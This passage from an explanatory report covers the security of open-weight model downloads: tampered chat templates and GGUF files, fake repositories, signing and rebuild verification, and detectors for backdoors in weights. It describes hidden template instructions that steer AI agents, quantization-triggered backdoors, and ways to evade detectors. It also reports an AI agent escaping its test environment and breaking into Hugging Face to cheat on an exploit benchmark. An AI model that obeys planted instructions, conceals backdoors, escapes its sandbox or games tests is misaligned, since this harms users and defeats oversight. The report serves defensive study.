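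Comparing the template with the developer's would have caught the timdedid models immediately, but the Mir2k models only after 26 November. A clean result applies only to the version checked, so the check has to be repeated whenever the file changes. Pinning the checked version by its hash would have blocked Mir2k's later templates, but not the program already in the file.

A template is much easier to inspect than a model's weights because the trigger and the hidden instruction are in readable text. A hurried reader could still miss them, since Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face shared only 3,130 distinct templates, so there are far fewer templates to inspect than files.

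Differences between templates are common and usually harmless. Hodgkinson compared the templates inside GGUF files with those shown in the same repositories and found that most mismatches reflected style or the needs of different programs. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the template, but it doesn't prove an attack. The comparison should use the original developer's template, because a malicious publisher controls both the GGUF file and the page that describes it.

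Llama.cpp and Ollama also let users supply a template they have reviewed instead of using the embedded one. Doing so would have blocked the hidden instructions in all five models. The Windows program would still have been in the Mir2k files, but nothing in the model's answers would have helped start it.

Rebuilding the file also removes the program. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, copies the weights into a new GGUF file and leaves out data that does not belong to the model. It can also replace a malicious template, but any backdoor in the weights remains. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which became public only on 27 November, and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

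## Why users trust what they find on a model hub

A user who does not inspect a model's files has to judge the model by its page on the hub. The page shows which account published the model, how often others have downloaded it, which base model it is supposed to come from and whether any scanner flagged it. Much of this information comes from the publisher, and attackers have found ways to misuse most of the rest.

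### Account names and verified organisations

A model's address on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1, an invented example from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). Hugging Face does not let two accounts hold the same name at once, but someone can still choose a name that resembles a well-known one or register a company's name before the company does.

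Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes both tactics. Attackers had already used them on PyPI and npm, the main sites for sharing Python and JavaScript code. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that spread in May 2026 came from an account called Open-OSS. A user who knew OpenAI's account name could have noticed the difference.

A company's name on an account can mislead even its own employees. Prompt Risk DB reproduces a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which a researcher opened an organisation account on Hugging Face in a company's name. The account was unverified, but employees assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the owner, the researcher could read and change all of them.

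Verification can help users who would otherwise be misled about who runs an account, but it doesn't test the models the account publishes. A real company can unknowingly fine-tune a backdoored model and release the result from a verified account.

Attackers also use the names of models that people are waiting for. In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles describes an upload named after the expected successor to DeepSeek-R1. It installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for someone else. The file format was a clue that the upload wasn't official, since it was a PyTorch file and DeepSeek publishes its official models as safetensors.

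### Addresses that change hands

A model address that was safe last year may now belong to someone else. When Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published their findings in September 2025, anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish a new model at one of that account's old addresses. Software that fetches models by name would then download the new owner's files.

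Users may notice if the developer deletes its account, because downloads fail until someone takes over the name. They are less likely to notice after a transfer. Suppose a company called DentalAI sells its models to another company, which moves them to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so hospitals that use the models don't need to change their software. If DentalAI then deletes its old account, an attacker can register the name and upload a model at the old address, which takes priority over the redirect. The hospitals' software then downloads the attacker's model, with no failed downloads beforehand to alert them.

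Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When Vertex AI ran it, they gained access to the isolated environment around the model. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the server running the model. They then removed the malicious code from their uploads.

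Customers had some reason to trust the Vertex AI listing, because each approved model had a green check mark. The mark meant that Google had verified that the model could run on its service, but customers could easily mistake it for a sign that the model was safe. Google now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them.

Beyond these two services, Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned addresses in thousands of open-source projects, including some popular ones, and in the catalogue of Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google. They do not report that criminals had used the method. Users can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of a model as well as its name. An attacker's new repository does not contain that version, so the download fails.

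### Download counts

A high download count suggests that many people have tried a model and found nothing wrong. The hub supplies the number, so a publisher cannot edit it directly, but automated downloads can raise it. In the first version of its notice on the fake Privacy Filter, HiddenLayer wrote that the repository's 200,000 downloads had occurred within a day and that the figure was probably inflated.

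A campaign in autumn 2026 shows that even a large count is weak evidence of what a model contains. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, summarises an investigation by Pluto Security. Starting in September, an attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories disguised as small Qwen2 test models. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are well suited to mining cryptocurrency.

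Users who switched on `trust_remote_code` allowed Python code in the repositories to run before any weights loaded, so the attack did not need a software flaw. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of permission as a critical security concern for model hubs in general, including Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

The most popular fake, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptominer, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so the attacker might still have had access after the miner was removed. By 28 October qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads.

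Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. Most downloads probably led to little or no mining, which fits the researchers' warning that the download count is not the number of infected servers. They saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment. The mining stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

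Researchers discovered the first wave through backup files the attacker had left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts after complaints, but the campaign resumed within days with 19 new repositories. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available.

### Scan results

Hugging Face shows the results of several scanners next to a model's files, including some from outside security companies such as Protect AI and JFrog. According to Antipov, these two companies' scanners searched the fake Qwen2 repositories for known malware and dangerous file formats, and neither recognised the Python code as harmful. Users therefore could not tell from these scan results whether a repository held a small language model or a miner.

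An earlier fake, with no reported connection to this one, had the same disguise. On 30 March, halaali198 (2026) reported in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that a repository's only "model" was a pickle file that opened a reverse shell. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the page either showed "No issue" or had not yet processed the file. Users can easily confuse these two states, because neither produces a warning.

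The file's size was more informative than the scan. At 10.2 kilobytes, the file had room for about 5,000 weights at 16 bits each, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions. Anyone who looked at the list of files could have seen that it did not contain Qwen2. Checking the size works only against attackers who leave out the model, and both Mir2k files contained a model.

A scan also covers a model only as it was on the scan date. Palo Alto Networks' *molla202 / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-barky_invisible_hippo* is the company's public record for one small model based on Qwen2.5. It lists the model as "Suspicious" because a PyTorch file appeared to run code when loaded, and dates the last scan to 23 October 2025. The record has separate headings for dangers in loading the file, backdoors, and dangers while the model runs. It lists no tests of quantized, merged or fine-tuned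 versions of the model.

A warning is also weak evidence, since Ohayon and colleagues estimate that nearly all "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face are false. But a user who trusted any model without a warning would have accepted both of the fake Qwen2 models above.

### Scores and declared base models

Benchmark scores on a model card come from the publisher, while those on a leaderboard come from whoever runs the tests. An independent score is harder to fake, but it applies only to the exact version tested, and it can still help an attacker. The backdoored StarCoder-3b and Gloaguen and colleagues' Galician model both outscored the ordinary versions before being quantized or fine-tuned, without anyone falsifying a result.

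Publishers also state which base model they started from. The claim may be false, as it was for the fake Qwen2 repository without any weights and for the credential-stealing program that an AI agent published as a fine-tuned Llama. A true claim lets the user compare the new version with its base, but it doesn't explain how the publisher changed the model. A publisher can correctly name Llama-3.2-1B as the base of a model that has been trained to become harmful the next time someone fine-tunes it.

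### Volunteers who convert other people's models

Many users never visit the original developer's page. They look for a GGUF file that fits on their computer and download it from an account they have used before, often one run by a volunteer. Faisal reports that Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories on 26 November 2026, about 7% of all its public model repositories. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 in April, so the number seems to have grown by a quarter in seven months, if both counts used the same definition.

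Developers make few of these files themselves. Alibaba's team, for example, made only 0.2% of the GGUF conversions of its Qwen models.

Users may trust a quantized model because of who converted it, even when the original came from a bad source. Suppose an unknown account publishes a fine-tuned model with a quantization-conditioned backdoor. The model passes safety tests and scores well, so a respected volunteer quantizes it with standard software and uploads it in several sizes. People who would not have downloaded anything from the unknown account now download the harmful files because they know the volunteer.

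The volunteer in this example has done nothing dishonest. A record of reliable conversions is good evidence that the files contain what the conversion program produced, but the backdoor was already in the weights before they were converted.

Converters are also better placed than most users to notice the problem, because they have both the full-precision model and the quantized one. A converter who gave the same harmful requests to both versions of the attacked Llama-3.2-3B from *Mind the Gap* would have seen the difference before uploading. The comparison would miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger, and harmful requests would not reveal one that inserts a brand name. Testing both versions would also take far more computing time than the conversion alone, especially for someone who publishes a dozen sizes of every model.

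The person who uploads a GGUF file controls its chat template as well as its weights, so a dishonest converter can replace either after their account has gained a following. The account Mir2k published its files first and changed their templates later, although it was only a few days old and had no reputation.

### Country of origin

Some American politicians want to judge models partly by where they come from. On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The House Select Committee on China announced the findings in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies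 Addicted to Chinese AI Models".

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The chairmen recommend barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

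Users have good reason to care who first trained a model. If the original developer plants a backdoor, users have no clean version to compare the model with. A model's origin also indicates which government can put legal pressure on its developer. The committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The experiments with quantization and fine-tuning show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still become harmful, but they do not show that any Chinese developer has released such a model.

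Country of origin is much less useful for judging the versions that people download. Researchers have planted these backdoors in Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama as well as in Alibaba's Qwen. A rule that accepted American base models would have accepted the attacked copies of Gemma, Phi and Llama. The fake models on Hugging Face also used both American and Chinese names, including OpenAI's and Meta's. When someone in another country fine-tunes a Chinese model and someone in a third country quantizes it, the country of origin shows only where the base model was made.

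Running a foreign model on one's own computers avoids the risk of sending data to its developer. While investigating an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. But local use would not have protected the company from a backdoor in the weights.

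The House report also has a group of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running". A company that uses an altered model would have to know the exact file and everyone who changed it, since "Qwen" could refer to Alibaba's release or to any of more than 150,000 models built on it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Every signal on a model's page also depends on the security of the hub. An intruder who could alter files on Hugging Face's servers might replace a well-known developer's model while the page still showed the model's real name, the developer's verified account and millions of downloads.

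On 9 July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment, and over the following days it broke into Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions up to 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on its test, ExploitGym, which required it to find and exploit software flaws. The agent had apparently concluded that the answers might be on Hugging Face. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with this test and a similar one.

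noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agent also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, which could have let it do more damage. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, and the company's published software packages matched their expected digital fingerprints.

Hugging Face first stated, on 16 July, that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, which is a weaker claim than having checked every file. The later timeline goes further and says that the intrusion did not affect any customer-facing models. Both statements come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze points out that no independent forensic team had confirmed them. Nothing published about the agent's goal suggests that it was trying to alter models, but an intruder with that goal might have used the same access to try to alter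 them.

### What attackers have used so far

The incidents on public hubs differ in where the attackers put the harmful material and in what the victim had to do:

| Case | Reported | Location of the attack | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI models | January 2025 | Pickle files | Loading the model |
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell | March 2026 | Pickle file | Loading the model |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter | May 2026 | Python script | Running the script |
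| Fake Qwen2 test models | October 2026 | Python code in the repository | Loading the model with `trust_remote_code` on |
| Fake Llama-3.2-1B from an AI agent | November 2026 | Python files, pickle files and chat template | Loading or running the model without the default protections |
| Mir2k models | November 2026 | Chat template and a program at the end of the GGUF file | Running a command from the model's answer |
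| timdedid models | November 2026 | Chat template | An agent obeying a false instruction |

In all seven cases, the attackers relied on code or on instructions in a template. None is confirmed to involve a backdoor that quantization, merging or fine-tuning activated. The backdoors in weights described earlier come from researchers' experiments.

Attackers may prefer malicious code to backdoored weights because it is easier. The person behind the fake Qwen2 models needed a short script and could count the money in a wallet. Planting a backdoor in weights takes training, and the attacker then has to hope that users will change the model in a suitable way and use it where the planted behaviour benefits the attacker.

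The table is also biased towards attacks that people know how to find. Düzgün's scan did not test how models behave, so it could not have detected a backdoor in the weights. Victims are also more likely to notice malicious code than a backdoor in the weights. A cryptominer slows down a server, and a reverse shell connects to an unfamiliar address. When a quantized model writes insecure code, the code looks like an ordinary programming mistake, so the developer who finds it has little reason to suspect the model's publisher.

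## What signing and provenance records can prove

The name on a model's page can mislead users, and the files can change after someone has checked them. A digital signature lets a user check who signed the files and whether they have changed since, without trusting the page. Provenance records describe how the files were made. When someone finds a poisoned model, both help trace where it came from, but neither involves testing how the model behaves.

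### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash is a fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes. KIberblick used this to recognise one of the timdedid models in Ollama's library.

A hash helps only if the user has the right one to compare it with. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash listed beside it. As Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a recorded hash can show that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was the right file to begin with.

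A signature links a hash to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. A program calculates the signature from the hash and the private key, and users check it with the public key. Nobody without the private key can make a valid signature for a different file. Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Provenance Before Coding*, describe two practical weaknesses. Signers have to protect their private keys for as long as they use them, and users need a way to find out whose public key they have.

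A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones. If every signature goes into such a log, a company can watch for signatures in its name that it did not make. The log cannot stop someone who has stolen the company's identity from signing, but anyone watching the log can detect the theft.

### One model through Sigstore

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets publishers sign files without having to keep a private key. IBM used it to sign its Granite models up to version 4.2, under the identity granite.preview@ibm.com.

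The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or a company's own login service, and receives a token that confirms their identity. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to the identity. The program then hashes each model file, signs the list of hashes and discards the private key. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in its log.

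To verify a model, the user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on that list. It also confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate and that the signing took place before the certificate expired. Finally, it checks that the identity and login service in the certificate match the ones the user expects. The instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have the user enter both expected values, because the software cannot determine who should have signed a particular model.

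The checks also depend on Sigstore's own code being secure. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen identity token forge valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers had fixed it on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it.

### Which files and which history

A signature on a model's weights alone leaves its other files unprotected. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification, OMS, covers every file with one signature over a list of the files and their hashes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature is a separate file, so publishers do not need to repackage their models. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate or an ordinary key.

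If the list includes the configuration and the chat template, changing either makes the check fail, just as changing the weights would. But *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and that people often edit templates and other supporting files afterwards. A GGUF file contains both the weights and the template, so a signature on the file covers both.

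Software developers also use signed records of how a program was built. The best-known framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record lists the system that built the program, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the build's inputs. For a fine-tuned model, the record could include the hashes of the base model and the training data.

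A signed record can be accurate even when the build it describes is malicious. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first batch of malicious releases came from the project's own release process and had valid signed records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no records. This difference helped investigators work out how each release was published, but a user who required a valid record would have accepted the first batch.

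An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licences. CycloneDX, a standard format for software inventories, has a version for machine learning. Organisations can use the inventory to enforce rules automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that blocked a correctly signed model because of the licence in its bill of materials. A rule like this depends on the publisher filling in the inventory honestly.

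### What a valid signature settles

Any change to a signed GGUF file changes its hash, so a signature check would fail if the operator of a mirror (a copy of the hub run by someone else) had added a hidden instruction to the file's chat template. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that signatures are most valuable in such cases, because a hub's own security does not extend to mirrors, company proxies or copies carried to offline machines. But a signature does not stop the signer from changing a file. The owner of the Mir2k account could have signed the clean templates and, four days later, the malicious ones.

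A look-alike account can sign its models too. The Open-OSS account could have put a valid signature on its fake Privacy Filter, which would have reassured a user who checked only for a valid signature. If the user's software had required OpenAI's identity, the check would have failed. Such a check works only if OpenAI signs its models and the user learns from a reliable source which identity OpenAI uses. That identity can also change. For Granite 5.0 and later models, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check for a certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, instead of the old Sigstore identity.

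If a hub confirms publishers' identities by account name, anyone who takes over an abandoned name could sign as its previous owner. Nesbitt reports a similar weakness at npm, which tied publishing permissions to a code repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. A hub could avoid the problem by putting a permanent account number in the certificate.

A valid signature also doesn't protect users when someone honestly quantizes a poisoned model. If an attacker signed the poisoned full-precision Llama-3.2-3B from *Mind the Gap*, and a volunteer signed the Q4_K_M file made from it, both signatures would be valid, but the file would still comply with most harmful requests. The signatures would help only after someone discovered the backdoor, when users could trace the file to its source model and look for other conversions of that model.

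The same applies to merging. Someone who combines a SMOKE model with an ordinary one can first verify that each is exactly what its publisher released. The merged weights match neither signed list, so whoever merged them has to sign the result. A record of the parent models and merging factors would let others repeat the merge, but their copy would contain the same active backdoor.

### Who signs, and who checks

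NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, where they carry a "Signed" badge. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 signed by NVIDIA. The signature confirms that the files came from NVIDIA, but the user has to trust that NVIDIA got them unaltered from Meta.

Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic Google prototype on Kaggle. Kaggle signed each model during upload under the uploader's account, checked the signature itself and displayed the result. This takes almost no effort from publishers, but someone with a stolen account could upload a model and get a valid signature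 for it.

Users still do most of the checking by hand. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares checksums (hashes that reveal damaged or altered downloads), but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate procedure that requires the user to install tools. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that servers that load models do not normally enforce signatures. An add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat distributes, does check a model before it starts, but only for workloads that an administrator has marked.

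No published count of signed models in 2026 seems to exist. Older figures cover a related practice, signing individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million changes made to Hugging Face models in 2023 and found about 1,240 with signatures, or one in 1,600. Hugging Face's site marked only 296 of them as verified. Why the rest failed verification is unknown, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys.

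### Why developers do or do not sign

The same study found that 97.1% of files published in 2023 on Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, had signatures. Maven Central requires them, and at most 2% of files were signed on each of the three sites without such a rule. The rule got people to sign, but only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were valid. Nearly all the failures involved public keys, which were often missing or out of date.

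Where signing is optional, low use discourages further use. Schorlemmer and colleagues observe that when few projects are signed, people cannot verify most of the software they depend on, so they stop checking signatures, which gives publishers little reason to sign. Nesbitt adds that signing has almost no visible benefit until something goes wrong. Engineers had asked Nesbitt several times what a signature would add to the hashes they already checked.

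Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. They found that Sigstore relieved people of managing keys, but difficulties fitting it into existing systems, privacy concerns and organisational factors still limited its use. The researchers recruited partly through the steering committee of in-toto, a related security project, so the participants were probably more favourable to signing than most developers. Volunteers who upload models in their spare time may see even less reason to sign them.

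More detailed records are even harder to introduce. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that found the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication.

### Rebuilding a quantized file

A converter who signs a GGUF file confirms having published it, but the signature does not show that the file is a faithful conversion of the original model. To check that, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write a conversion as

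Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized file and T the conversion. W is the full-precision model, θ the recipe that sets the number format of each tensor, and C the importance matrix, a set of statistics from sample text that helps the converter choose the rounded values. M covers the chat template and other parts that are not weights. E is the computing environment, including the version of the converter and how someone compiled it.

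Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a record of all five inputs. Anyone could then rebuild the file and publish the result in a transparency log, so most users would not need to repeat the work. If the conversion always gives the same bytes, a single altered weight produces a different hash. Comparing hashes would therefore expose attacks like the one in *LLMQuA*, where the attacker changes weights during quantization.

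Publishers do not yet record enough to make this possible. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded the computing environment. Only 19 model cards included the version of llama.cpp the publisher used. For 148 of the repositories, the full-precision weights and any importance matrix seemed to be available, so only the record was missing.

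The environment matters because processors can round the same calculation differently. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.44 becomes 1.4 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.04. Differences like this can change the step size that a k-quant converter chooses. With default settings, Intel-type (x86) and ARM computers produced different files in three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai compared. Changing one compiler setting made the files match in all four formats and had no measurable effect on quality, but that setting was still not llama.cpp's default in September 2026.

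The zero out of 198 is a count of missing records, not of failed rebuilds. A verifier can also guess the settings, and Patodiya's exact rebuilds of broken Ollama files show that this can work. Liu and Tsai tried it on files from one publisher, using the publisher's own full-precision models and importance matrices. The table shows how many tensors matched in the Q4_K_M versions:

| Model (number of tensors) | x86, recipe named on the card | x86, actual recipe | ARM default, actual recipe |
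|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (335) | 260 | 335 | 193 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (335) | 260 | 335 | 193 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (441) | 341 | 441 | 252 |
| Granite-4.2-3b (363) | 263 | 363 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B (339) | 170 | 170 | 141 |

For the first four models, the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the standard "Q4_K_M" recipe does, so the name alone did not fully specify the recipe. A verifier can recover it from the deployed file, which lists each tensor's format. For Qwen2.5-7B the standard recipe was correct, but the publisher had used an older version of llama.cpp whose output depends on the exact processor. None of the environments that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the file.

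They also tried to recalculate the importance matrix for the smallest model from the same sample text. None of its 186 entries came out identical. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Converters therefore need to publish the matrix itself, not just a link to the sample text. None of the signing and provenance specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires them to do so.

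### When the rebuild does not match

If a verifier does not know the environment, a mismatch may come from harmless rounding or from tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether the size of the differences could distinguish the two. Rebuilding a model without tampering mostly moved weights by tiny amounts, while changing a stored 4-bit value usually moved a weight much further. But a verifier allowing for several possible environments could miss about two million small changes scattered through a model with 1.5 billion weights.

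A targeted change was more dangerous. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by altering only the numbers for a single word, and their statistical checks did not detect it. The approach failed on one of three prompts, so it does not give an attacker full control, but it shows that a close match does not prove a conversion is free of tampering.

Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. If a file has N blocks, of which m have been altered, a verifier who rebuilds k of them finds at least one altered block with probability

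P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten altered blocks in a million, rebuilding 10,000 blocks gives only about a 10% chance of finding one. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend rebuilding the whole file.

An exact match between a rebuilt file and the published one gives no protection against a poisoned source. Some defences against such a source would also prevent a match. EFRAP and QuantGuard change how weights round, so a converter who used either would publish a safer file that differed from the standard conversion. Others could reproduce that file only if the signed record named the defence.

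Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's conversions, which run on ordinary processors. GPTQ and AWQ usually run on graphics processors, where reproducing a conversion exactly may be harder. Those conversions could instead run in a trusted execution environment, hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then trust the hardware's maker instead of repeating the conversion.

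### Comparing a model with its claimed base

Outsiders can rarely rebuild a fine-tuned model, because they would need the training data and every setting, but they can compare its weights with those of the base model the publisher names. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with largely unrelated weights.

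A statistical test measures how unlikely the observed similarity would be if the models were unrelated. For two lists of n independent random numbers centred on zero, the cosine similarity is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.00003 for a billion weights, so a similarity of 0.99 would be almost impossible by chance. Real weights are not independent, so a tester also needs to measure the similarity between models known to be unrelated. Extensive further training makes a relationship harder to recognise. A high similarity also does not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

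Such a comparison could expose a model falsely labeled as based on Llama, but not the attacked copies of Llama described earlier, because those do descend from Meta's model. The small weight changes behind a quantization-conditioned backdoor can be especially hard to detect this way.

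## Testing weights and behaviour for backdoors

A correctly signed and faithfully converted model can still contain a backdoor, so checking for one means examining the weights or testing the model's behaviour. Some detectors need only the weights and a few related models. Others run the suspect model, compare its internal activity with that of a trusted model, or monitor it during use. A hub that holds the original files can use most of these methods, while someone who has downloaded a single GGUF file can use only a few.

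### Reading the weights

Fine-tuning a model to respond to a trigger changes how its layers react to the words in that trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for this change without running the suspect model. The tester needs the suspect's weights, its base model and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base.

The test subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a matrix of differences, ΔW, for each layer. It then goes through every token in the vocabulary (49,152 in most of the experiments). For each token k, the base model supplies the list of numbers, xₖ, that a layer would receive when reading that token. The score is the size of the result when the difference acts on those numbers:

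score(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

A high score alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. The test therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is from its average in harmless models. For example, a token that scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.8 in harmless models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, is only 0.5 standard deviations above average. A token that scores 2.0 is much more suspicious if its average is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.2, because it is 6 standard deviations above average. The test repeats this in several early layers and reports the token with the highest result, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

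Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 models with ordinary backdoors. These backdoors made the models agree with a user's wrong answer when a two-word trigger phrase appeared. In all 14 models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar also tested the method on three backdoors without the comparison with harmless models, and it failed on all three.

An attacker who knows about the test can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep their trigger's score low, using two triggers and four strengths of this countermeasure. The test picked out the wrong token in all eight, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model, so reporting one candidate from each place would have found it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms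 that would cause. The test also failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor lay in deeper layers and harmless-looking changes filled the early ones.

These models had at most 0.5 billion weights and learned a single artificial task. The test may not work as well on larger models. Khilar cites an evaluation in which a different weight-based detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

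Some weight-based detectors classify a file as clean or poisoned without identifying a trigger. PEFTGuard, for example, examines a transformed version of an adapter's weights. According to Khilar's review, similar detectors have separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in some tests, but they need examples of both for training. One used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A hub could assemble such a collection, but the collection would still lack examples of undiscovered attacks.

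The QHijack-LoRA adapters, which become harmful when the user quantizes the base model, might be hard for such detectors to catch. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared the adapters with the clean originals on three simple measures of their weights, and no measure differed by more than 1%. PEFTGuard can use more detailed patterns, so the comparison does not show whether it would detect the attack.

Some backdoors may also be impossible to find by testing the weights. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The proofs do not cover attackers who plant a backdoor by training on examples, as nearly all attackers in this field do. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that a tester with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples.

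### Searching for a trigger by running the model

A tester who can run the model can look for an input that makes it misbehave, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest on this problem, one common search method recovered about 16% of the triggers. Khilar notes that this was about as good as sampling random sentences.

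Testers who know what a backdoor does may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to its trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

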